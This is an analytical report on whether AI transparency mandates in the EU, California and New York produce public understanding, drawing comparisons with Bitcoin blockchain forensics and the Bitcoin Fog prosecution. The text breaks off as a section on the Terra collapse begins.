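# Does Mandated Openness of AI Logs and Weights Produce Public Understanding?

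## What AI developers must disclose, and what would count as public understanding

AI transparency laws require companies that build or use artificial intelligence to publish information about it or give that information to an official body. The European Union, California and New York have all passed such requirements, called disclosure mandates, since 2024, and members of the US Congress have proposed a national one. Supporters argue that people cannot trust, avoid or challenge a system they know nothing about. Some want to go further than existing laws and require companies to publish the records of what their systems do, or the models themselves.

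Publishing AI records may not lead to public understanding. The records are long and technical, and the people best equipped to read them may be competitors, consultants and lawyers, while the people a system affects may never look. Blockchains, government data portals and hospital price lists became public earlier, so there is evidence on who reads this kind of material and what they do with it.

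### Logs and weights

A log is a time-ordered record of a system's inputs, outputs and actions and, for some AI systems, the reasoning they wrote out. Suppose someone asks an AI agent (a model that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, over many steps) to book a train from Lyon to Turin. The log might show the request at 09:14:02, a search of a timetable site at 09:14:06, a written note at 09:14:09 that the cheapest train leaves too early, and a payment of €49 at 09:14:31. Four entries are easy to follow, but an agent that works for hours can leave thousands, many of them pointing to files or web pages that the log does not contain. Logs kept so that someone can later reconstruct and check what happened are called an audit trail.

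Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's code, they are enough to run it. A toy model for scoring loan applicants could have just two weights, multiplying income by 0.8 and existing debt by −0.5, then adding the results. These weights almost explain the decision, since anyone can see that debt counts against the applicant. The largest version of Apertus, a Swiss language model, has about 70 billion weights, and nobody can look up what a given one means. Researchers with the necessary equipment can learn a good deal by running and probing such a model.

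A log records what a system did on particular occasions, but it may not help predict what the system would do on others. Anyone who holds the weights can test the model on new cases, but the weights don't record who has used the model or for what.

### Who receives what

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Suppliers and organisations that use the systems must keep the logs for at least six months. National authorities can obtain the logs on a reasoned request, but the public cannot. These rules are not yet binding. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, a 2026 amendment delayed the deadline for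 stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic and a way for the EU to buy time.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from their developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026) summarises these powers in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Officials mostly keep what they learn this way to themselves. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter of a training course on data protection and AI, explains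 that authorities can in certain cases see even the data sets and source code of a high-risk system, but must keep the company's information confidential, especially its trade secrets.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the law names no agency to enforce it, so enforcement will probably fall to the state's attorney general under a general consumer law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk and places its main duties on the largest developers, who must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which publishes an anonymised annual summary of them. New York's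 RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

In March 2026, three members of the U.S. House unveiled the bipartisan AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission decide what the largest developers must publish about training and testing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). Don Beyer, the bill's lead co-sponsor, said its backers did not want companies "giving away their secret sauce". The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the next Congress opens in January 2027.

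| Law or bill | What the company must provide | Who receives it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | The system's supplier and user keep them; authorities on request | Applies from 2 December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documents; access for official evaluations | AI Office, in confidence | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
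| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Summary of training content | The public | In force since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| California AB 2013 | High-level summary of training data | The public | In force since 1 January 2026; no dedicated enforcer |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and model reports | The public, with redactions | In force since 1 January 2026; the attorney general enforces |
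| California SB 53 | Reports of serious incidents | Office of Emergency Services | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | The public, with redactions | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Reports of serious incidents | A state office | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal H.R. 8094 | Information on training and testing | The public | Not law |

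The public gets training-data summaries, safety frameworks and model reports, all written by the companies themselves. Logs, source code, incident reports and the results of official tests go to regulators. None of these laws requires a company to publish raw logs or weights. The AI Act does give developers an incentive to release their weights freely, by excusing some who do so from part of the paperwork.

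Two smaller provisions of the AI Act give information to the public or to individuals. Article 49 sets up a public register of high-risk systems, and Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of the part such a system played in a decision that seriously affected them. From December 2027, some users of high-risk systems must also complete fundamental rights assessments, but these go to the market surveillance authority (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

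### Compliance with the training-data duties

An outsider can check compliance with the EU's training-data duty by looking for the published summary. Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, using a template the AI Office issued in July 2025. The template has fields for public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic (AI-generated) data. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* notes that the Commission wanted narrative description rather than technical detail, to protect trade secrets. The law firm Slaughter and May adds that the summary must appear on the developer's website and wherever it distributes the model, by the time the model enters the EU market.

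The form therefore limits what even a conscientious developer can tell readers. The digital policy group Open Future had proposed requiring exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, and complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office settled for broad ranges.

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duty. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from the largest companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI). They found four from other developers, along with a Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but lacked its title. They broke the template into 242 checks, scored each as sufficient, partial or insufficient, gave more weight to the important ones, and combined the scores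 into two grades. The transparency grade covers how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is, and the usefulness grade covers how easily readers can find and understand it.

Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, got an A and an A+. Summaries from Hugging Face, Bria AI and the Polish project SpeakLeash scored between C+ and A. Microsoft's got a D and an F. In answer to the template's question about the use of public data, the company had written that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by the same researchers in March 2026, reported that four of the five passed and that the leading developers had published no summary to assess. It argued that if small teams could fill in the form, well-funded laboratories could too.

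The grades are better evidence about the summaries than about their readers. One researcher scored each summary, and a second reviewed the scores with the first rather than scoring independently. No author or publisher tried to use a summary to pursue a claim. Bria, for example, received an A for usefulness, but it trains only on licensed data, about which the template requires little, so its summary could be complete while giving readers fairly little information.

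The number of published summaries rose quickly with enforcement. Around the middle of 2026, Maynard, who compiles the filings on a personal website, counted filings for eleven models from seven providers. By 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained its powers, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). On 2 December the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. Part of that growth comes from summaries for older models. Microsoft, for example, published 12 of the 16 summaries still awaiting a grade, several of them for early versions of Phi. The list of missing summaries is provisional, because a developer does not always have to write a new summary for a variant of an existing model.

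The quality of the summaries did not keep pace. Every OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta summary that the AI Accountability Lab had graded by December got a D+ for usefulness, and Google's got a C. The seven summaries with a top grade for usefulness came from four small developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI. In August the lab gave reasons for the low marks. Most developers say they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that is updated periodically, but not which version, so nobody can work out which pages were included. The template has a field for the websites a developer crawled, but no developer had named any. Some companies write that they "may" filter illegal content, without saying whether they did. The lab campaigns for fuller disclosure and its grades reflect its own reading of the law, but anyone can check that a version number is missing.

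Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. The requests covered security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Answers to such requests go to the Commission, which in November put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An open letter to the European Council, which Uuk describes, urged EU leaders to make sure that such requests can lead to evaluations, fines and even removal from the market.

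California's experience with AB 2013 is similar on a smaller scale. Shen and colleagues read the first disclosures and found that OpenAI's and Google's were short and general. In a single disclosure for all its generative AI services, Google says the data "may" include copyrighted material. Anthropic's disclosure was the most detailed, but none was specific enough to help anyone protect their personal data or copyright. This is partly because legislators, under pressure from industry, had cut the requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", and from counts of data points to general ranges.

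### What would count as public understanding

A company can comply with all of this without the public understanding any more than before. Judging a mandate by its effect on understanding means tracing the information from the company to the people it concerns, and five things have to go right between the two.

Disclosure produces public understanding in a useful sense only if five conditions hold. First, people must be able to get the record, which a researcher can test by trying to find it with an ordinary search. Second, someone must read it. Downloads and citations give a rough measure of this. Third, the reader must interpret it correctly, which researchers can check only against answers independently known to be correct. Fourth, the conclusion must reach the people the system affects, which surveys can establish. Fifth, those people must be able to act on it, for example by complaining,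 suing, changing supplier or voting differently.

People can come to understand a published record in two ways. In first-hand understanding, a person reads the record and draws correct conclusions from it. In second-hand understanding, a person learns what the record shows from an intermediary, which is a firm, journalist, researcher, campaign group or piece of software that turns raw records into something others can use. Which way is realistic depends largely on how much time, skill, computing and extra data it takes to draw a conclusion from the record. When it takes a lot, nearly everyone depends on intermediaries, so it matters who pays them and whether anyone can check their work.

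The EU training-data summaries do poorly on this test. They are harder to find than they should be. The AI Accountability Lab found several only by accident, and OpenAI's was in a general help page about the AI Act. The known readers are researchers, campaigners, a blogger and some reporters. Maynard thinks a single summary is of little use and that any value comes from comparing many, which is an intermediary's job.

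Accuracy is even harder because, as Shen and colleagues explain, outsiders can seldom verify a summary by questioning the model. A model may never reproduce a line from a book it learned from, and it can also produce passages word for word that never appeared in its training data. A photographer who reads that a developer used "publicly available" images also has little to act on, because that description doesn't show whether the developer used the photographer's own pictures.

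David Heald's work on government transparency distinguishes nominal transparency, where information is merely available, from effective transparency, where some audience can process and use it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) builds on this distinction with a stricter standard, under which openness about a public AI system is meaningful only if it connects with people's lives and gives them some possibility of acting. Much technical documentation fails this standard even when it is complete.

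### Theories of why disclosure fails

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) makes the best-known argument against equating openness with understanding. It disputes the assumption that people who can see inside a system will know how it works and so be able to control it. An algorithm may change faster than anyone can inspect it. Its effects also come from the people, data and institutions around it, so a reader who studies only the code or the weights may miss the cause of a harm. Visibility also changes little for people who have no power to act on what they see. Someone who can see exactly why an agency refused a benefit, but has no way to appeal, is hardly better off. Ananny and Crawford would have investigators look across the whole arrangement of people and machines. Of the five conditions, their argument bears on correct reading and the ability to act, so better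 access does not answer it.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that a disclosure mandate succeeds only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and ordinary people notice it, read it, understand it and use it in a decision. They argue that people face too many disclosures to read even the important ones, and that many lack the background to interpret them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not expect simpler forms to solve this, because simplifying a complicated matter leaves out the details that make it complicated. They say that people facing an unfamiliar choice mostly want advice.

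That is a strong argument against expecting the public to understand AI records first-hand. It is much weaker against expecting people to learn about them from advisers, since a good adviser needs the data even if the client does not.

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies and came to a more hopeful view. They found that disclosure works when the information enters a decision people are already making, and when the company notices the change in their behaviour and responds. Their model case is the hygiene grade in a restaurant window. Diners see the letter when choosing where to eat, and the restaurant loses customers if it is a C. However, Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the Shen paper, has argued that grading schemes can draw inspectors away from more serious hazards.

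The two camps disagree mainly over whether disclosure's failures can be fixed with time. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think the failures are built into the method, while Graham, writing later about AI in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, treats them as normal early faults. US financial reporting began in 1933 and 1934 without standardised accounts and did not cover banks or railways. Investors came to rely on it, accountants, auditors and rating agencies developed an interest in keeping it going, and Congress tightened the rules after successive crises. This is a good example of disclosure improving, though arguably a favourable one, because investors had money at stake and could pay specialists to read accounts for them. A job applicant rejected by a CV-sorting program has no comparable profession to call on.

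Shen and colleagues apply these ideas to AI training data and divide the problem into three gaps. The specification gap is between a law's aim and the disclosures it requires. They rank disclosures by how much each reveals, from written descriptions of the data, to a yes-or-no service for checking whether it includes a given document, to access to the whole dataset. Then they match each aim with the least disclosure that could achieve it. A writer who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular novel needs the yes-or-no service. No current law provides for one, so the writer gets a description, which wouldn't answer the question even if the company complied fully.

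The enforcement gap is the difference between duties on paper and duties that somebody checks. American food labels, which AI policymakers often cite as a model, have this gap. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Enforcement of AB 2013 looks weaker still. A private plaintiff must show a loss caused by the failure to disclose, not by the use of the data itself. A frank disclosure could also help copyright owners sue, so a developer may reasonably prefer a $2,500 penalty.

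Disclosure can fail to achieve its purpose even if the information is suitable and true, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Readers may not understand the information, or may have no better product to switch to if every capable model was trained on much the same web pages. Companies may also respond in ways that defeat the purpose. After a US law required labels to declare sesame, for example, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried less risk than leaving it out. Shen and colleagues conclude that full disclosures would overwhelm ordinary consumers, and that mandates should equip journalists, academics and non-profit groups to interpret them.

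This framework offers illustrations but does not measure how often each gap occurs. Its account of enforcement fits what happened in Europe, where the leading developers had published no summaries in January 2026 but dozens by December, once fines were possible. Those summaries were rated low for usefulness, which fits the specification gap equally well.

### What mandates can achieve

Deterrence, one of the main benefits of mandates, does not require the public to read what is disclosed. A company that knows it must publish its error rates has a reason to lower them first. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that organisations that make decisions about people act, to varying degrees, as agents of the public, and that an agent nobody can observe is free to serve its own interests. Disclosure lets the public supervise these organisations.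 This works only if some competent reader is likely to look and bad news would hurt the company, so the difference between a fine of 3% of turnover and one of $2,500 matters a great deal.

Mandates also allow people to contest decisions. Someone who is refused a loan needs to know roughly what counted against them before they can say it was wrong. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how an automated decision used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* similarly argues that model parameters and source code do not help an average individual, though they might help a technically skilled one or a civil society organisation. So the best disclosure for contesting a decision is a short explanation to the person affected, which is very different from a bulk release.

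Cofone and Strandburg begin with a program that Amazon built to screen CVs, which turned out to disadvantage women. They propose that organisations disclose how often their systems err, in which direction, and for which groups. Such figures reveal almost nothing that an applicant could use to cheat or a rival could copy. Large disparities would create a presumption that the organisation must disclose more, unless it can justify them. This is one of the few proposals that would produce information an ordinary reader can grasp with little effort, such as that a system wrongly rejects one group twice as often as another.

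Cofone and Strandburg treat competitors as a separate audience, who may copy what they read or use it to build something better. When xAI, the developer of Grok, sued in 2025 to block AB 2013, it argued that the law hands rivals a roadmap to its methods and that nobody has made clear what consumers would do with the information, according to Shen and colleagues' summary of the complaint. OpenAI responded to the same law with a few general sentences that reveal little about its methods. But a list of every source and the amount taken from each would be useful to a copyright owner, and at least as useful to a rival laboratory, which has the staff to read it.

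## Bitcoin: how specialist firms put names to a public ledger

Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain, is far more open than anything an AI law requires. It lists every transaction since 2009, and anyone can download it for free. Yet police forces, tax agencies and cryptocurrency exchanges mostly pay specialist firms to read it, because it records where money went but not who owned it. Few other public records come with so much evidence about whether people read them correctly. Researchers have checked the work of the leading firm, Chainalysis, against seized records, and a US court has heard a long argument about its software.

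### What anyone can see

Each entry in the ledger gives the time of a transaction, the amounts, and the addresses that sent and received the money. A bitcoin address is a string of letters and numbers that works like an account number, except that anyone can create one in seconds without giving a name, and one person can hold thousands. Spending from an address requires the matching private key, a secret number used to sign the payment. Free websites called block explorers let anyone type in an address and see every payment in or out.

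The ledger contains no names or reasons for payment. It also doesn't show which addresses belong to the same person, so a reader can't easily tell a purchase from someone moving their own savings. Investigators have to use clues from how people spend to link an anonymous entry to a real person or organisation, a process they call attribution.

Paying in bitcoin is a little like paying with banknotes. The payer's software spends one or more amounts the payer received earlier, each in full. If they add up to more than the price, the software sends the difference back to the payer as change, usually at a new address. The example below has two transactions and five addresses, and leaves out the small network fee.

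| Transaction | Paid from | Paid to |
|---|---|---|
| First | A (0.6 bitcoin) and B (0.5) | C (1.0) and D (0.1) |
| Second | D (0.1) and E (0.3) | C (0.4) |

### From an address to a name

An investigator begins by working out which addresses share an owner. The standard rule of thumb is the multi-input heuristic, also called the co-spend heuristic, which groups addresses that pay into the same transaction. Each paying address needs its own key and people rarely share keys, so the addresses in a group, called a cluster, probably have one owner. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) points out that the white paper that introduced Bitcoin already mentioned this idea. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) cites a test in which the heuristic linked 69.34% of addresses on average. It links so many partly because people reuse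 old addresses and combine their coins when they don't need to.

The investigator next guesses which address received the payer's change. In the first transaction, C received a round number and D, a new address, received an odd remainder, so D looks like the payer's change. If so, A, B, D and E all belong to one person. Without this guess, the investigator has nothing to connect A and B to D and E. But the payer might have sent 1.0 bitcoin to a shop and 0.1 to a friend in the same transaction, in which case D and E belong to the friend. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) describes clustering as "more intuitive than rigorous" and notes that many studies leave out guesses about change, while others rely on a single one.

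The investigator doesn't yet know the name of any address's owner. To find out who owns C, the investigator can place a small order with an online shop. If the shop asks for payment to C, whoever owns the other four addresses has paid that shop 1.4 bitcoin. Test payments also work on mixers, services that pool customers' coins and pay out different ones to hide where the money came from. *Unmixing the mix* (2025) surveyed 20 mixers, sent two test transactions and found patterns that pointed to particular services. One was the peeling chain, in which a large sum shrinks step by step as small payments split off.

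The payer's name usually comes from an exchange, a company where people buy and sell cryptocurrency. Many exchanges check their customers' identities, so if the coins at E came from one, police can ask which customer withdrew them. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* describes a link to an exchange as arguably the most important clue in practice. But the exchange can only name the customer who sent coins to E, and that customer may have been paying somebody else. The multi-input heuristic then extends the name from E to D, and only the guess about change extends it to A and B.

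Tracing firms do this on a very large scale and add information of their own. According to Money Laundering News (2024), a law firm's blog, Chainalysis's main product, Reactor, applies the multi-input heuristic, looks for behaviour specific to particular services, and uses outside sources such as data leaks, court documents and exchange records. Chainalysis says on its website that it has hundreds of rules for specific services, and that many of its customers are exchanges, which share thousands of addresses with it every day. A newcomer who copies the full ledger still has no way to copy Chainalysis's labels.

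### When several people share a transaction

The multi-input heuristic fails when several people pay into one transaction, as they do in a privacy technique called CoinJoin. Each participant signs only for their own coins, so nobody has to share a key. Suppose address A belongs to a nurse and address B to a drug dealer, and each pays 0.5 bitcoin into a CoinJoin that sends 0.5 to each of two new addresses. The heuristic would treat the nurse and the dealer as one person.

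The error then spreads, because the software merges every address already in the two clusters. If the nurse had 40 addresses and the dealer 3,000, a single CoinJoin would lead the software to assign all 3,040 to one owner, and all the nurse's past payments would look like the dealer's. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* warns that such mistakes can lead to missed or even false convictions.

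Analysts try to leave CoinJoins out and can often recognise them by their identical payments, but they miss some. *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to check clusters for mistakes afterwards. A neural network learns a numerical description of each address from the transactions around it, and the method then arranges the addresses in each cluster as a tree, by similarity. If a cluster splits into two very different branches, it may wrongly combine addresses from two owners.

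A correct cluster can also mislead, because exchanges and many mixers hold their customers' coins under their own keys. The cluster then identifies the company but not the customer who owned the money.

### How accurate the firms are

Testing any of this requires ground truth, meaning correct answers from an independent source. Usually only the operator of a service knows for certain which addresses the service controls. Researchers have obtained lists of these addresses from criminal services that police had seized and from reports that legitimate companies must file by law.

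In *Ghost Clusters*, Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) compared Chainalysis's attributions with seized records from the mixer BestMixer and two online black markets, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. They first interviewed front-line investigators about how they trace money, so that the tests would resemble real police work. They then compared the addresses, the money that flowed through them and the role each address played.

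Chainalysis identified between 24.54% and 94.85% of the addresses a service used, depending on the service, with under 0.5% false positives. So when it attributed an address to one of these services it was almost always right, but it could miss most of a service's addresses. If a market had 10,000 addresses, at the lowest rate the firm would identify about 2,450 of them, and a payment to any of the other 7,550 would look unrelated to the market.

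Thomson Reuters puts the three services' false-positive rates at 0.01%, 0.15% and 0.11%, and links them to the firms' main customers, the police, who face a high burden of proof in court. Wrongly identifying an address may lead to an innocent person losing their savings or liberty, while missing one may only deprive a detective of a lead. Missed addresses matter more to an exchange trying to keep out drug money. Alison Jimenez, of the consultancy Dynamic Securities Analytics, has drawn attention to how many there were.

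The results are also hard to generalise because coverage changed over time, and much of it depended on whether Chainalysis had identified a few key addresses. Lubbertsen and colleagues had the same difficulty when they brought in a second tracing firm, so the low error rate shouldn't be credited to the whole industry. Chainalysis now advertises a false-positive rate of about 0.01% and 95% coverage of illicit addresses, the best of the three figures on each measure.

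*Hazy Transparency* (2026) objects that Chainalysis already knew these services well. The exchange MEXC reposted this unsigned article, apparently from the news site Blockhead. Its writers are not neutral, since they had contributed to a court brief arguing that Chainalysis's tools were sometimes inaccurate. They point out that police had seized all three services long before the study, and that tracing firms build their tools partly with what they learn from such seizures. Testing a method on cases its designers could have studied, which statisticians call in-sample testing, tends to overstate its accuracy.

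This is a fair objection, but the writers offer no evidence that Chainalysis tuned its software to these three services. If the firm had worked from the seized lists, it probably would not have missed about three quarters of the addresses in one of them. The low error rate is more open to doubt. Police and exchanges watch famous black markets closely, so someone was more likely to notice and correct a wrong label there than on an obscure service.

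The same writers also tested the multi-input heuristic themselves. They took ten pools of Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain, rewrote the deposits and withdrawals as if they were Bitcoin CoinJoins, and applied the heuristic. In every pool, the false-positive rate was at least 7% and the share of missed addresses was at least 18%. In four pools, both were above 50%. The writers admit that the test was "particularly brutal", since the heuristic's assumption doesn't hold for a mixer like this. I expect any competent firm would avoid using the heuristic there, so the results are weak evidence about Chainalysis. But the writers also point out that an investigator looking at an unfamiliar service may not know whether the assumption holds, which is a harder problem.

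In *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026) tested the heuristic on ordinary businesses. They checked its results against the addresses that European crypto companies must by law report as under their control. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026) describes a reporting duty of this kind in Austria. Müller and colleagues scored the heuristic on nine measures and got very different results depending on which addresses they counted.

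When only the reported addresses are counted, the heuristic never merged two reporting companies, and its recall was 0.71, meaning that it found 71% of the pairs of addresses that belonged together. Most of the pairs it found came from one large company, and it failed almost completely for some of the others. Counting pairs gives large companies far more weight, because 1,000 addresses make 499,500 pairs and ten addresses make only 45. With two companies of those sizes, a method that grouped the large one perfectly and failed completely on the small one would still have a recall above 0.99.

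The scores fell further when the team counted every address in each cluster, including those that no company had reported. Precision, the share of the grouping that is correct, was 0.36, and recall was 0.44. For example, a cluster might hold four addresses that a company reported and six that nobody did. Because it contains no rival's addresses, its precision is 100% if the test ignores the six, but 40% if the test counts them as errors. Some of the six could still belong to the company, since companies may not have reported all their addresses, and the true precision would then be higher.

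These results are compatible with *Ghost Clusters* because the two teams tested different things. Lubbertsen and colleagues tested Chainalysis's finished product. Its makers can discard doubtful clusters, write rules for particular services and check their labels with customers. Discarding doubtful addresses produces few false positives and many gaps, which is the pattern they found. Müller and colleagues tested the heuristic alone, on a different kind of service. Much of Chainalysis's accuracy may therefore come from its private work, although neither team compared the product and the heuristic on the same services. If so, people trying to read the ledger independently would struggle to match that accuracy, because they have the heuristic but not the private work.

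### The Bitcoin Fog case

Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish national, has spent years contesting the findings of Reactor, Chainalysis's software. US authorities arrested him in Los Angeles in 2021 for running Bitcoin Fog, an early mixer. L33tz and Baydakova, whose article *Sterlingov Appeal* is sympathetic to the defence, report that prosecutors say the mixer handled about $336 million, including $78 million linked to darknet markets. Sterlingov admits using Bitcoin Fog but denies operating it. The government's experts used Reactor to attribute more than 900,000 addresses to the mixer and to trace payments between it and Sterlingov.

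Before the trial, the defence tried to exclude this evidence. Under the Daubert test, a US judge considers whether anyone has tested an expert's method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and how widely the field accepts it. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains that earlier courts had mostly considered blockchain tracing when police wanted a search warrant, which requires much less certainty.

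Chainalysis's witness, Elizabeth Bisbee, did not know of an error rate for the company's Reactor software, and the company confirmed in July 2023 that it had not recorded its rates of false positives and false negatives, according to an opinion piece reproduced by Cryptonewz (2023). The defence also objected that Reactor had never been peer reviewed, according to Money Laundering News. At the court's urging, the government gave the defence a more detailed account of the software's behavioural rules. A ruling quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy shows that the government considered that document sensitive.

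Chainalysis understandably keeps its methods private, since rivals could copy them and mixers could change their behaviour to avoid detection. But the secrecy meant that the defence, which could see every transaction, had only a partial account of how the government's experts had interpreted them. According to a guest post in Bitcoin Magazine, Jonelle Still, an expert for the defence from the rival firm CipherTrace, argued that tracing should be used only to generate leads and called for an independent audit of Chainalysis.

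Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence in February 2024 and called the software "highly reliable—and, if anything, conservative", as Fortune (2024) reported. The court answered the defence partly by noting that people can check clusters by hand. Luke Scholl, an FBI specialist, had manually traced undercover payments to Bitcoin Fog through the public ledger, and his results matched Reactor's. A competitor's software had also produced similar, though not identical, clusters, and the defence could have run its own checks.

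That reply works well for the multi-input heuristic, since anyone can look up a transaction and see which addresses paid into it. It is less convincing given the scale of the evidence, because checking 900,000 addresses at one minute each would take more than seven years of full-time work. A reader of the ledger also cannot confirm a label that came from a leak or an exchange's private records. A manual check can show that particular links are sound, but a defendant would need considerable money and expertise to test the whole cluster.

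Judge Moss also relied on a review by a confidential cooperating defendant, who found the clustered addresses 99.9146% accurate. That figure is impressive, but checking the addresses in a cluster cannot show how many the software left out. Scholl testified that exchanges' replies to subpoenas regularly confirmed Chainalysis's labels. This is better evidence because it comes from many cases, but nobody had used it to calculate an error rate. Moss also gave weight to how widely police and businesses use the software. Fortune criticized some of this reasoning as circular, and the criticism has some merit because customers may trust the software for the same untested reasons.

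A jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024, and the sentence was twelve and a half years in prison. Besides the tracing, prosecutors had forum posts, items found in Sterlingov's possession and an analysis of the IP addresses behind various accounts.

The judges spent much of the May 2026 appeal hearing on whether a court in Washington could hear the case. They also questioned the IP analysis. An expert had concluded that one person had "likely" used several accounts, partly because logins from the same IP address came a minute apart. One judge asked how often that would happen by chance, and said the expert had given no baseline. The defence had made much the same complaint about Reactor.

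The appeal also shows that a complete trail can still leave room for argument. As L33tz and Baydakova describe it, 36 bitcoin left an exchange account in Sterlingov's own name for an outside address, shown on the government's chart as a piggy bank with a question mark. The coins then passed through several more addresses to Bitcoin Fog. Sterlingov's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, said that investigators had settled on Sterlingov because "his was the only name they could find". Ekeland has an obvious interest in saying so, but tracing does depend on someone having given their name to an exchange.

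The appeals court later upheld the conviction, finding the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the mixer sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The forensic argument in May had centred on IP addresses, so the decision may do little to settle how courts should treat clustering. Müller and colleagues recommend that judges and prosecutors weigh the heuristic's reliability separately for each use, whether to justify a suspicion, freeze assets or prove guilt at trial.

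### Who pays for the analysis and who benefits

Chainalysis sells its investigation software to police, tax agencies, regulators and private businesses, according to Contrary Research, which writes about companies for investors. It also sells exchanges a related service that screens their customers' payments for links to crime. Its competitors include TRM Labs and the exchange Coinbase, which sells a tool called Tracer. Investors also study blockchain data, but mostly to follow markets rather than to identify people.

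The police have gained a great deal from tracing. Chainalysis says its investigation product had helped law enforcement recover more than $11 billion by April 2024. Marrinan (2025), in *Blockchain*, reports that authorities seized over $22 billion in two months of 2025. Both figures come from companies with an interest in the market, and neither shows how much money went back to victims. Seizures also usually draw on informants, searches and confiscated devices as well as tracing. Still, the public ledger gives fraud victims a better chance of recovering coins that have passed through a dozen addresses, even if the victims never look at it.

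That benefit reaches people indirectly, through a detective who has learned from a firm what the ledger shows. People harmed by an attribution depend on the same intermediaries. An exchange customer whose account is frozen over a suspicious payment may not know which firm supplied the label, let alone what the label was based on.

Free tools let outsiders do some of this tracing themselves. A block explorer is enough to follow the money from a simple theft from one address to the next, and guides such as *Blockchain Forensics* direct beginners to tracing software, data platforms and online communities where they can learn more advanced techniques. Amateurs lack the firms' private labels and cannot compel an exchange to name a customer, so they often have to stop where police would send a subpoena. But they can publish every transaction in a trace, which lets any reader with a block explorer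 check the route.

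## The Terra collapse: investors with the same data and different losses

Depositors on Terra, a blockchain network that collapsed in May 2022, had a strong reason to read its public ledger, which recorded the loans and subsidies their savings depended on. The crash wiped out about $50 billion in market value in three days. Liu, Makarov and Schoar (2023) later used the ledger in *Anatomy of a Run* and found that wealthier and more sophisticated investors left first and lost much less. The economists argue that openness may even widen the gap between investors when a system is complex. They have good evidence that openness did not protect small depositors, but much less evidence that it made things worse for them.

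### How UST was supposed to stay at a dollar

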